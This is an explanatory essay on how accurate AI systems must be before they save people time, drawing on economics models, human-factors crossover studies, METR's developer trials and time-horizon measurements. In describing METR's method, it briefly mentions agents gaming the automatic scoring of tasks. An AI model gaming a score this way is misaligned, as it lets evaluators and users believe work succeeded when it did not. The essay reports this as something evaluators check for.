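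The sudden switch depends partly on the straight-line assumption. If each additional task is harder to hand over than the last, workers delegate only some of their tasks and the change is gradual, though poor checkers can still delegate too much. Huang and colleagues use data on radiologists only to show how an employer could estimate the quantities in the model, so the sharp divide between workers is still a theoretical prediction.

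### When 95% is too little, or beside the point

In *95% is Not All You Need*, the economists Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans argue against the "95% Rule", the idea that organisations put AI to use once it reaches some high level of accuracy. In their model, the AI's value also depends on the loss from a wrong decision, the cost of checking and the other sources of information available. Fong's slides on the paper, *95% Accuracy Is Not All You Need*, describe the model. A decision-maker has to identify which of several possible situations is real. Acting on the right answer brings a gain, acting on a wrong one brings a loss, and doing nothing brings neither. The AI always gives an answer and doesn't signal when it is wrong. A conventional statistical method is right less often but reports when it has no answer.

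Suppose a right action gains $100 and a wrong one costs $10,000. If the decision-maker acts on every answer, an AI that is right 95% of the time loses $405 per case on average. A statistical method that finds the answer in 60% of cases and otherwise reports nothing gains $60. If the decision-maker can check each AI answer for $20 and do nothing when it is wrong, the AI gains $75 and is the better choice. If the check costs $50, the AI gains $45 and the statistical method is better. These figures assume that both tools are free to use.

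In this example, acting on the AI's answers without checking them would require more than 99% accuracy, so 95% is not enough. With a $20 check, raising accuracy from 95% to 97% is worth $2 per case, while halving the cost of the check is worth $10. Fong notes that the model assumes people check perfectly. When they miss some errors, the case for using the AI in such high-stakes decisions is weaker than the model implies.

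*Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* (Bryan and Gans, 2026) applies the argument to training. People combine an AI's predictions with their own checks and with other models, so the AI's value depends on what it adds to these. Bryan and Gans conclude that maximising the AI's average accuracy is generally the wrong goal. They also find that the best way to train a model can change abruptly when economic conditions change slightly.

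Two invented models for the one-hour task show how this can happen. One is right 92% of the time, but its errors look plausible and the checker misses 30% of them. The other is right only 85% of the time, but its errors are obvious and the checker misses 2%. With a 10-minute check, each task takes an average of 30 minutes with the more accurate model and 23 with the less accurate one. With no check, the averages are 50 and 92. The less accurate model with a check is the better choice until a check takes about 37 minutes, after which the more accurate model without a check is better. A developer training a model for this user should switch at the same point from making errors easy to spot to raising accuracy.

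Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argued in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) that predictable performance may be worth a small loss of accuracy when people make the final decision.

### Will automatic checking remove the problem?

If checks became free and perfect, the break-even accuracy would fall to a/H, and nobody would have to choose between reading everything and reading nothing. Lean comes close to providing such checks for formal proofs, and good software tests partly provide them for code. More kinds of work will probably become checkable in this way, and low success rates would then be enough for many more uses.

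For most other work, the obvious automatic checker is another AI model. According to Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu call this a "tempting shortcut". If both models share mistaken assumptions, the checker will miss the resulting errors. In the one-hour task, if an AI checker cut the checking time from 10 minutes to 1 but missed 30% of errors instead of 10%, the break-even accuracy would rise from 58% to 74%. The faster check would lower the break-even accuracy only if it missed less than about 14% of errors.

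In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much checking people could safely skip when four models did six kinds of document work, such as extracting the terms of investment funds and reconciling accounts. For each set-up, Ahuja used half the cases to decide which outputs a person had to review, then used the other half to test whether the remaining errors made up no more than 1% of the output.

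| What the model had to do | Share of output a person must review | Set-ups within the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Give an answer only | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Cite sources and state its confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Do both and check its own answer | 44% | 16 of 20 |

Citations and stated confidence halved the reviewing because they helped people decide what to skip. The self-check saved little more reviewing, took nearly twice as long as citations and confidence alone, and did not measurably improve accuracy. The difference between 17 and 16 set-ups is too small to show that the self-check did harm. On summaries of real company filings, the stated confidence was almost useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones. Most of the other documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so Ahuja expects worse results in practice. He also points out that where checking takes much less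 work than doing the task, as in copying fields out of a document, a tool can be worth using even if a person reviews everything.

Better models will let some users stop checking altogether, but those users need evidence that a system has passed the threshold for doing so. In the one-hour task, that upper threshold is about 98%. To show with 95% confidence that a system is above it, a company would need 145 test cases without a single error. A system with a true accuracy of 99% has less than a one in four chance of achieving that. Allowing any errors means the test needs more cases. A threshold of 99.9% requires about 3,000 cases without an error. In *The Verification Tax*, a theoretical preprint, Wang (2026) finds that testing whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted also requires more cases with known answers as the model's errors become rarer. In the worst case, no number of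 opinions from other models can replace those answers.

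## How reliable must an aid be before people work better with it?

The formulas so far assume that people know how accurate a system is and use it accordingly. Real users ignore good advice, follow bad advice and lose time deciding which is which. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have measured the result by comparing people who have an imperfect aid with people who have none. The reliability at which the two groups do equally well is called the crossover.

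### A crossover near 70%

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, pooled 35 such comparisons from 20 studies by their count, or 16 according to *Separation Management*, a report by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The aids were alarms and similar detectors, and reliability meant the share of all cases, including those with nothing to detect, that the aid classified correctly. Users could see the same raw information the aid used and knew the aid could be wrong.

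Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison +1 if people did significantly better with the aid than without it, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2. The scores rose with the aid's reliability, and a straight line fitted to them crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Below that reliability, people tended to do worse with the aid.

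People may keep relying on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable even when they would do better to ignore it, according to Wickens and Colcombe in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. Wickens and Dixon found that reliability mattered more when people were busy. Someone who is also flying an aircraft, for example, has little time to look at the raw information.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with a finer measure, because a large difference in a small study can fail to reach significance and score zero. They divided the difference between the average results with and without the aid by the spread of the results, which gives an effect size, d. For 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the fitted line was

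d = 7.11r − 4.64

where r is reliability. It crosses zero at 65%, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%, and reliability explains only about a quarter of the variation in d. Some of their comparisons show why.

| Task | Reliability of the aid | Other tasks at the same time | Effect of the aid (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight | 60% | Yes | −2.37 to +0.37 |
| Drone operation | 64% | Yes | −0.78 to −0.42 |
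| Visual search | 67% | No | +2.89 to +3.23 |
| Driving | 71% | No | +1.07 |
| Drone operation | 80% | Yes | −0.33 to −0.02 |

All nine comparisons in which people did worse with the aid came from the simulated-flight and drone studies, both by the same research group. Those two studies also supplied every comparison with an aid less than 67% reliable, so the effect of an unreliable aid can't be separated from the effect of having too much else to do. People did better with the aid in all 19 comparisons where they had only the aided task. Rein and colleagues acknowledge that without the two studies there would be no crossover.

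The 70% figure is an average over a particular mix of alarm-like tasks, and an operator handling several tasks at once may need a much more reliable aid than someone with only one. The figure is not evidence of how reliable a system that drafts replies or writes code must be, because wrong outputs there cause a different kind of harm.

### The same aid above and below the line

The FAA wanted to know whether its Conflict Probe, software that predicts when aircraft will come too close together, was accurate enough to show on more controllers' screens. Rein and colleagues found that the answer depended on how they counted the pairs of aircraft that the software correctly did not flag. Its reliability was above the confidence interval for the crossover if they gave it credit for all of these pairs, and below the interval if they gave it credit for none.

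Two aids with the same reliability can make different mistakes. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a traffic display for conflicts. They tested two alarms that each classified 60 of 80 events correctly. One missed ten conflicts and gave ten false alarms, while the other missed four and gave 16. Pilots complied less readily with the alarm that gave more false alarms, yet they detected conflicts more accurately and did better at the tracking task when using it. This is likely because it missed fewer conflicts, so they could keep their eyes on the tracking task until it sounded.

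This advantage may not hold for more reliable aids or other jobs. In a baggage-screening experiment with a 95% reliable aid, the doctoral thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* found no evidence that false alarms harmed people's performance more than misses did.

### Good aids, poorly used

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) asked participants to decide whether a signal was present, either alone or with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved their performance, but the 60% aid did not. This is consistent with a crossover between 60% and 85%, although the 60% aid failed to help rather than making performance worse.

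Participants also fell further short of what was possible as the aid improved. Ignoring a 96% aid sacrifices much more accuracy than ignoring a 60% aid, which is only 10 percentage points better than guessing between two equally likely answers. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone could reach 96% by copying the better aid, but would reach only 88% by relying on their own judgement in a random half of cases. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* found that people with a highly sensitive aid that also displayed its level of certainty did little better than the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled. Pairs of people working together combined their judgements far more efficiently.

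An aid can also help with one task at the expense of another. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* compared four alarm systems, from 68.75% to 93.75% reliable, with no alarm. All four improved monitoring, but with the least reliable alarm, people had to give more attention to monitoring and did relatively worse at their other task. A trial that measured only monitoring would have underestimated how reliable the alarm must be before people work better with it.

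### Correcting a machine's transcript

Speech recognition also has accuracy thresholds above which it helps people. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *The Effect of Speech Recognition Accuracy Rates on the Usefulness and Usability of Webcast Archives* (Munteanu, Baecker and colleagues, 2006) tested how well people answered questions about recorded lectures using transcripts with different error rates. Their performance fell steadily as errors increased, and the researchers judged transcripts acceptable at error rates of up to 25%.

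*The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency* (Gaur, Lasecki and colleagues, 2016) found that people produced a correct transcript faster by editing an automatic transcript than by typing from scratch only when the automatic transcript's error rate was below 30%. This threshold depends on how long it takes to find and fix a wrong word compared with typing a new one, so its resemblance to the 70% crossover for alarms is a coincidence.

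Speech recognition has now passed both thresholds for clear speech. Whisper, a system that OpenAI released in 2022, had an error rate of 2.7% on audiobook recordings, and newer systems do better. But the same version of Whisper had an error rate of 36.4% on meetings recorded with a distant microphone, so a typist would still have done better to transcribe that recording from scratch than to correct Whisper's transcript.

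### Developers who thought they were faster

The aids in these experiments gave simple verdicts, but a programmer with an AI coding tool has to decide when to ask for help, what to ask for and how much of the result to keep. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of such tools, run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. Most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then leading models.

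Developers in a trial took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Like the people using the unreliable alarms, the developers were free to ignore the tool. It probably slowed them down partly because they were so good without it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to its code. The faster a person works unaided, the higher the tool's success rate must be to save them time. This fits with the finding that the slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew well. Becker and colleagues warn that comparisons between groups of tasks are only suggestive, and that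 people working on new projects or unfamiliar code might well have been faster with AI.

In a later post on communicating its results, METR (2025) described "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" as a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers". This matters for anyone who sets a threshold by asking users whether a tool helps, because these developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest but were wrong about whether AI would shorten them.

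METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. For the original developers, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new ones, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero effect, and METR considers both estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, which may also reflect a drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

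Most of these problems cause the data to underrepresent the tasks and people that gain most from AI, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, though it is hard to tell how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside re-analysis, estimates a speedup of 20% after adjusting for selection with values deliberately chosen to favour a high figure.

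Records of actual use give much higher estimates. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Compared with the time the staff actually spent, these estimates suggest that they worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on those tasks. The post describes this as a soft upper bound on the real gain. The real gain may be smaller partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who quickly builds a dashboard that would have taken days has not gained days of value if the dashboard wasn't worth days of work. A METR survey of 349 technical workers (2026) therefore asked how much more value they created with AI as well as how much faster they worked.

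A tool can save its user time but take up more of a colleague's. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of more than 700 software companies. After the companies introduced coding agents, the amount of code rose by 30%, but the rate at which they completed planned work did not change significantly. The time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49%. The comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that a threshold measured on individual developers may be too low for their team.

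### Why rare errors slip through

As an aid improves, it makes fewer errors, but its users miss a larger share of them. One reason is that they check less often. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) pooled experiments in which people could check an aid's verdict against other information before acting. The more reliable the aid was, the more often they accepted its verdict without checking. That can be sensible, since most of the skipped checks would have found no error.

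People also miss rare things when they do look. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The final column of the table follows from their results.

| Share of images with a target | Share of targets missed | Missed targets per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
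| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

When a target almost never appears, people decide more quickly that it is absent. People are also poor at monitoring for long periods, which is the job that full automation leaves them, according to *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014). In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) applies the same concern to AI-generated text, writing that reviewers do less work to judge a more accurate model's output partly because they stop looking as hard.

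If the searchers' results carried over to checking AI output, a better system would still leave fewer uncaught errors. But cutting the error rate fiftyfold, from 50% to 1%, would reduce uncaught errors only about twelvefold.

How much inattention to rare errors raises the threshold depends on what the threshold is for. In the one-hour task of the previous section, a checked system starts to save time at 58% accuracy, when errors are still common, so the inattention barely matters. It matters much more to a company that limits uncaught errors to, say, five per 1,000 outputs. Suppose the company tests its checkers on a batch in which half the outputs are wrong, and they miss 7% of the errors. It would conclude that 93% accuracy is enough, since there would be 70 errors per 1,000 outputs and 7% of 70 is about five. But with so few outputs wrong, the checkers would miss at least 16% of the errors,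 and more than 11 per 1,000 outputs would get through. To stay within the limit, the system would have to be about 98% accurate.

### Practice, planted errors and better displays

Wolfe and colleagues later reported a partial remedy in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when these became rare again. Airport screening systems use a related method, inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags.

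A company could likewise plant errors in AI output, as long as it removed them afterwards. If one output in 100 is wrong, adding ten planted errors per 100 outputs raises the share of wrong outputs to 10%. In the search experiment, misses fell from 30% to 16% with the same increase in frequency. At those rates, checkers would review 10% more outputs and catch 20% more real errors. But the planted errors would have to resemble real ones, or checkers would learn to tell them apart.

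Better displays have had less consistent results. An alarm can report how likely a danger is instead of only sounding or staying silent. Schuler found that people adjusted to an alarm slightly faster when they were given information about its reliability. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a "maybe" level. With the extra level, pilots responded to conflicts faster when the tracking task was easy but more slowly when it was hard, which is when they most needed help.

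People who check an aid's work also need to keep the skill to catch its errors. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments and found that the more of a job automation did, the better people performed in routine operation and the worse they coped when the automation failed. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. After hospitals introduced AI to help detect growths called adenomas, the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' effort may explain part of the drop.

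Gan and Gan also model an organisation that decides how much practice to give its staff while an automated checker does most of the checking. With the best checker, the organisation catches 99.3% of errors, against 86.8% with the worst. But with the best checker it has no reason to pay for routine practice, so when the checker first breaks down, its staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% if they had been using the worst one. These figures come from assumed values, but evidence from aviation also suggests that practice matters. Among 126 airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor of skill at landing by hand than total experience.

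Some regulators require people to keep in practice. In the United States, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to stay on active status. Without such a rule, users' own skills can decline until an aid that has not improved passes the threshold of usefulness.

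## How does the length of a task change the reliability that is needed?

To fix a bug, an AI agent has to find the faulty code, work out the cause, change the code and run the tests. Each of these takes several actions, and one early mistake can spoil everything after it. The longer the task, the more reliable each step has to be, and an agent that rarely gets a step wrong may still fail most long tasks.

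### Chains of steps

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability s whatever happens in the others. The success rate for the whole task is

p = s^n

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of 100-step tasks. At 99.9% per step, it completes 90%. To complete 95%, it can make only about one error in 2,000 steps, or one in 20,000 if the tasks have 1,000 steps.

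Under this formula, steady progress on single steps produces a late, steep rise in the success rate on long tasks. In the table, each new model makes half as many errors per step as the one before.

| Model | Success per step | Tasks of 10 steps | Tasks of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 43% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 96% | 66% | 2% |
| 3 | 98% | 82% | 13% |
| 4 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
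| 6 | 99.75% | 98% | 78% |

Someone with ten-step tasks gets most of the benefit from the first three models, while someone with 100-step tasks gets almost no benefit from the first two. The success rate on the 100-step tasks then climbs from 13% to 61% in two releases. If that person can check results easily and breaks even at 20%, the system becomes worth using between the third model and the fourth.

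METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that early agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

An agent that can correct its own mistakes needs less reliability per step than the formula implies. One that gets 99% of steps right, but notices and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, does as well as one that gets 99.9% right and fixes none. Checking partway through also helps. Suppose a perfect checker inspects the work after every ten steps and the agent repeats any block that fails. At 99% per step, the agent takes about 111 steps on average to finish a 100-step task. If the checker inspects only the finished work and the agent starts again after each failure, the average rises to about 273 steps.

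### Were "emergent abilities" real?

The steep rise in the last column was central to a dispute about language models in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In arithmetic, for example, scores stayed close to zero as models grew and then rose sharply.

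Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule produced most of the sudden jumps in ability seen as models grow. If a sum has a five-digit answer and the benchmark gives a mark only when every digit is right, a model that gets 50% of digits right scores about 3%. At 80% of digits it scores about 33%, and at 95% about 77%. When they scored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by how far each answer was from the correct one, symbol by symbol, performance improved smoothly with size. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they identified on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave a mark only if the model ranked the right multiple-choice option first.

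Later work supported part of the original claim. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss, which measures how badly they predict text in training. On some benchmarks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, and this pattern remained under smoother scoring rules.

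How much a partly correct output is worth matters more to a user than whether a jump in scores comes from the model or the scoring rule. An accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so all-or-nothing scoring reflects the sum's value to her, and the jump is real for her. A letter with one bad sentence is still useful, because it needs only one edit. Measuring success on each step can give early warning of a jump, because it improves long before success on the whole task does.

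### How METR measures a time horizon

The number of steps, n, is hard to determine because two people would divide the same repair job differently. METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the four-stage method.

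1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do them, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If two people succeed, in one hour and in four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.
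3. The agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it gamed the scoring.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve, the logistic, to the agent's success rate at each length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

If a task is d doublings longer than the 50% horizon, the logistic curve gives a success rate of

p = 1 / (1 + e^(βd))

where β is the slope of the curve and d is negative for shorter tasks. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the researchers put the average slope on their original tasks at roughly 0.6. Each doubling of length then multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

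A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR pays are new to each task, like freelance contractors. An employee who knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task in far less time, so giving it to an agent might save far less than two hours' pay.

Half of attempts fail at the 50% horizon, and one in five fail at the 80% horizon. Either level can be enough for a user who can easily check every output, but both are far below the 98% at which checking stopped being worthwhile in the earlier one-hour example.

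Ord (2025) reports in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR chose a 50% success rate as its main level because it is the easiest to estimate robustly. Estimating a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and broken tasks would distort the result more. If one task in 100 had a faulty scoring program that rejected every answer, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

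### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

Users who need 99% therefore have to infer it from the figures at 50% and 80%. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple way to do so. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time, however far it has got. This is the chain of steps again, with minutes in place of steps. Success then decays with length in the way that a radioactive substance decays with time, and the 50% horizon, h, is the half-life. For a task of length t,

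p = 0.5^(t/h)

Solving for the length at which the success rate is p gives

t/h = ln(p) / ln(0.5)

Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks should complete 64% of two-hour tasks. An agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 0.32 of its 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of it. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by roughly ten.

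METR's estimates on its original set of tasks give ratios below 0.32. Ord quotes the estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a forum post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) repeats those for GPT-5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

Between the first model and the last, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. The headline 50% figure would therefore have greatly overstated the gain for someone who needed 80% success.

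The ratio partly reflects the fitted curve, though. A logistic curve is symmetrical, so it can't flatten at only one end. When a model starts to succeed on more of the very long tasks, the whole curve becomes flatter and crosses 80% at a shorter length, even if the model does as well on short tasks as before.

Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 lie within this range, where a small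 change in the success rate can move the horizon by many minutes, so the difference between 25 and 27 minutes probably means nothing.

### Failure becomes less likely as a task goes on

Ord's model was a starting assumption, and he has since given it up. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical statisticians use when the risk of failure changes over time. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

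p = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the risk is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI system, between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for people. Larger models failed less often throughout, but their k was no closer to the human value. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord fully accepts the correction and puts k at around 0.6 for most agents.

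The change has opposite effects for long and short tasks. The table shows the longest task that an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can do at each success rate, under the two models and under METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.6.

| Success rate needed | Constant risk (k = 1) | Falling risk (k = 0.6) | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.6 h | 8.1 h | 9.9 h |
| 80% | 39 min | 18 min | 24 min |
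| 90% | 18 min | 5 min | 9 min |
| 98% | 3.5 min | 20 s | 80 s |
| 99% | 104 s | 6 s | 36 s |

A user who checks every result and breaks even at a 20% success rate can delegate much longer tasks than Ord's original model implied, provided that the costs of attempts and checks grow in proportion to task length. A user who wants to skip the checks needs a 98% success rate and can delegate almost nothing. On a 104-second task, the success rate is 99% if the risk of failure is constant but 95% if the risk falls as the task goes on, which means five times as many failures.

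The data are not enough to show which curve is right at high success rates. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven language models and the logistic for seven others. The curves nearly coincide at success rates between 20% and 80%, where most of the evidence lies. They diverge at higher rates, where Hamilton estimates that telling them apart could take more than 10,000 tasks. Ord reads Hamilton's fits as putting the Weibull 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic one, a wider gap than in the table. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

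The Weibull may also fit very short tasks poorly. With the human value of k, a person with a two-hour horizon would fail 13% of tasks lasting 104 seconds, which seems high for a skilled professional.

Ord had pointed out earlier that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make risk appear to fall even if agents don't recover from their mistakes. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half of its tasks and 30 minutes on the rest. It completes 45% of two-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. If all its tasks had the same constant risk, an agent that completed 45% of two-hour tasks would complete only 20% of four-hour tasks. The risk on each task in the mixture is constant, but most of the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. If this is what happens in METR's data, a user would gain more from learning to recognise the easy tasks than from waiting for agents that correct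 themselves better.

People also fail more often on long tasks. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. A constant risk of failure per hour would have reduced that second figure to 0.4%. A LessWrong post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, therefore warns against treating the trend at a fixed success rate as a direct measure of progress towards human performance. A threshold of usefulness also depends on how often people fail. If the person who would otherwise do a 12-hour task often fails at it, the system can be the better choice even if it succeeds less than 80% of the time. However, an employee who knows the job would probably fail less often than METR's testers did.

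### Succeeding every time

Some jobs repeat the same task rather than combining different steps. An agent that reconciles a company's accounts every night, with a 99% chance of success each night, has a 74% chance of getting through 30 nights without a failure.

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this, called pass^k, with the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Here k is the number of repeats, and pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds on c of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible sets of k trials that contain only successes. With six successes in eight trials and k = 2, that is 15 of 28 sets, or 54%.

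Pass^k depends on how failures are spread across tasks as well as on the average success rate. At an average of 80%, pass^5 is 33% if every task is equally difficult for the agent, but 80% if all the failures fall on the same fifth of tasks. In Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had been equally difficult for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%.

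METR's results for GPT-5 show a similar mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate would be 50%, its chance of succeeding in all six of six attempts (pass^6) would be 34%, and its chance of succeeding at least once in six would be 66%. The 66% applies to a user who can check each result and try again, and the 34% to a user who needs the same job done correctly six times in a row with nobody checking.

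Six attempts per task are also too few to establish high reliability. An agent with a true success rate of only 61% on a task would succeed on all six attempts about 5% of the time.

In early 2026, Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on two agent benchmarks. They measured how consistent the agents were across repeated runs, how well they handled changed conditions, how predictable their failures were and how much harm those failures did. Recent models were much more capable than older ones but only slightly more reliable. Models have improved since then, but the result is a reason not to infer reliability from a rising average score.

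### The latest horizons and their limits

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If an agent completes most of the longest tasks in a set, the task length at which it would start to fail is outside the range of the data, so researchers have to estimate it by extending the curve.

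METR published its next update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people much longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the technology news site The Information.

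If that working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the three curves in the table above put the 99% horizon at 2, 12 or 35 minutes. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace to those at 50% and 80%, which would happen if each new model cut the risk of failure by the same factor at every point in a task. The 99% horizon would then lengthen but remain about the same fraction of the 50% horizon.

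The choice of tasks limits what the figures can show as much as the curve does. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. The November update included work that calls for judgement, such as designing new tests for AI systems. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful.

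OpenAI has published success rates for its agents on its researchers' own work. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives the rates by task length, measured as the time a person would have needed.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | Latest figures (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

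Doubling the length cut the latest success rate from 46% to 35%. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the rate would have fallen to 21%, so these figures favour a slower decline. MIT researchers have also found that success falls slowly with length on other kinds of work. A slow decline is a drawback for anyone who needs high reliability, because shortening the task then helps little. A logistic curve through the two latest figures reaches 80% success only when the task is cut to about 15 minutes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar estimate of 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, and puts Google's figure at about nine minutes.

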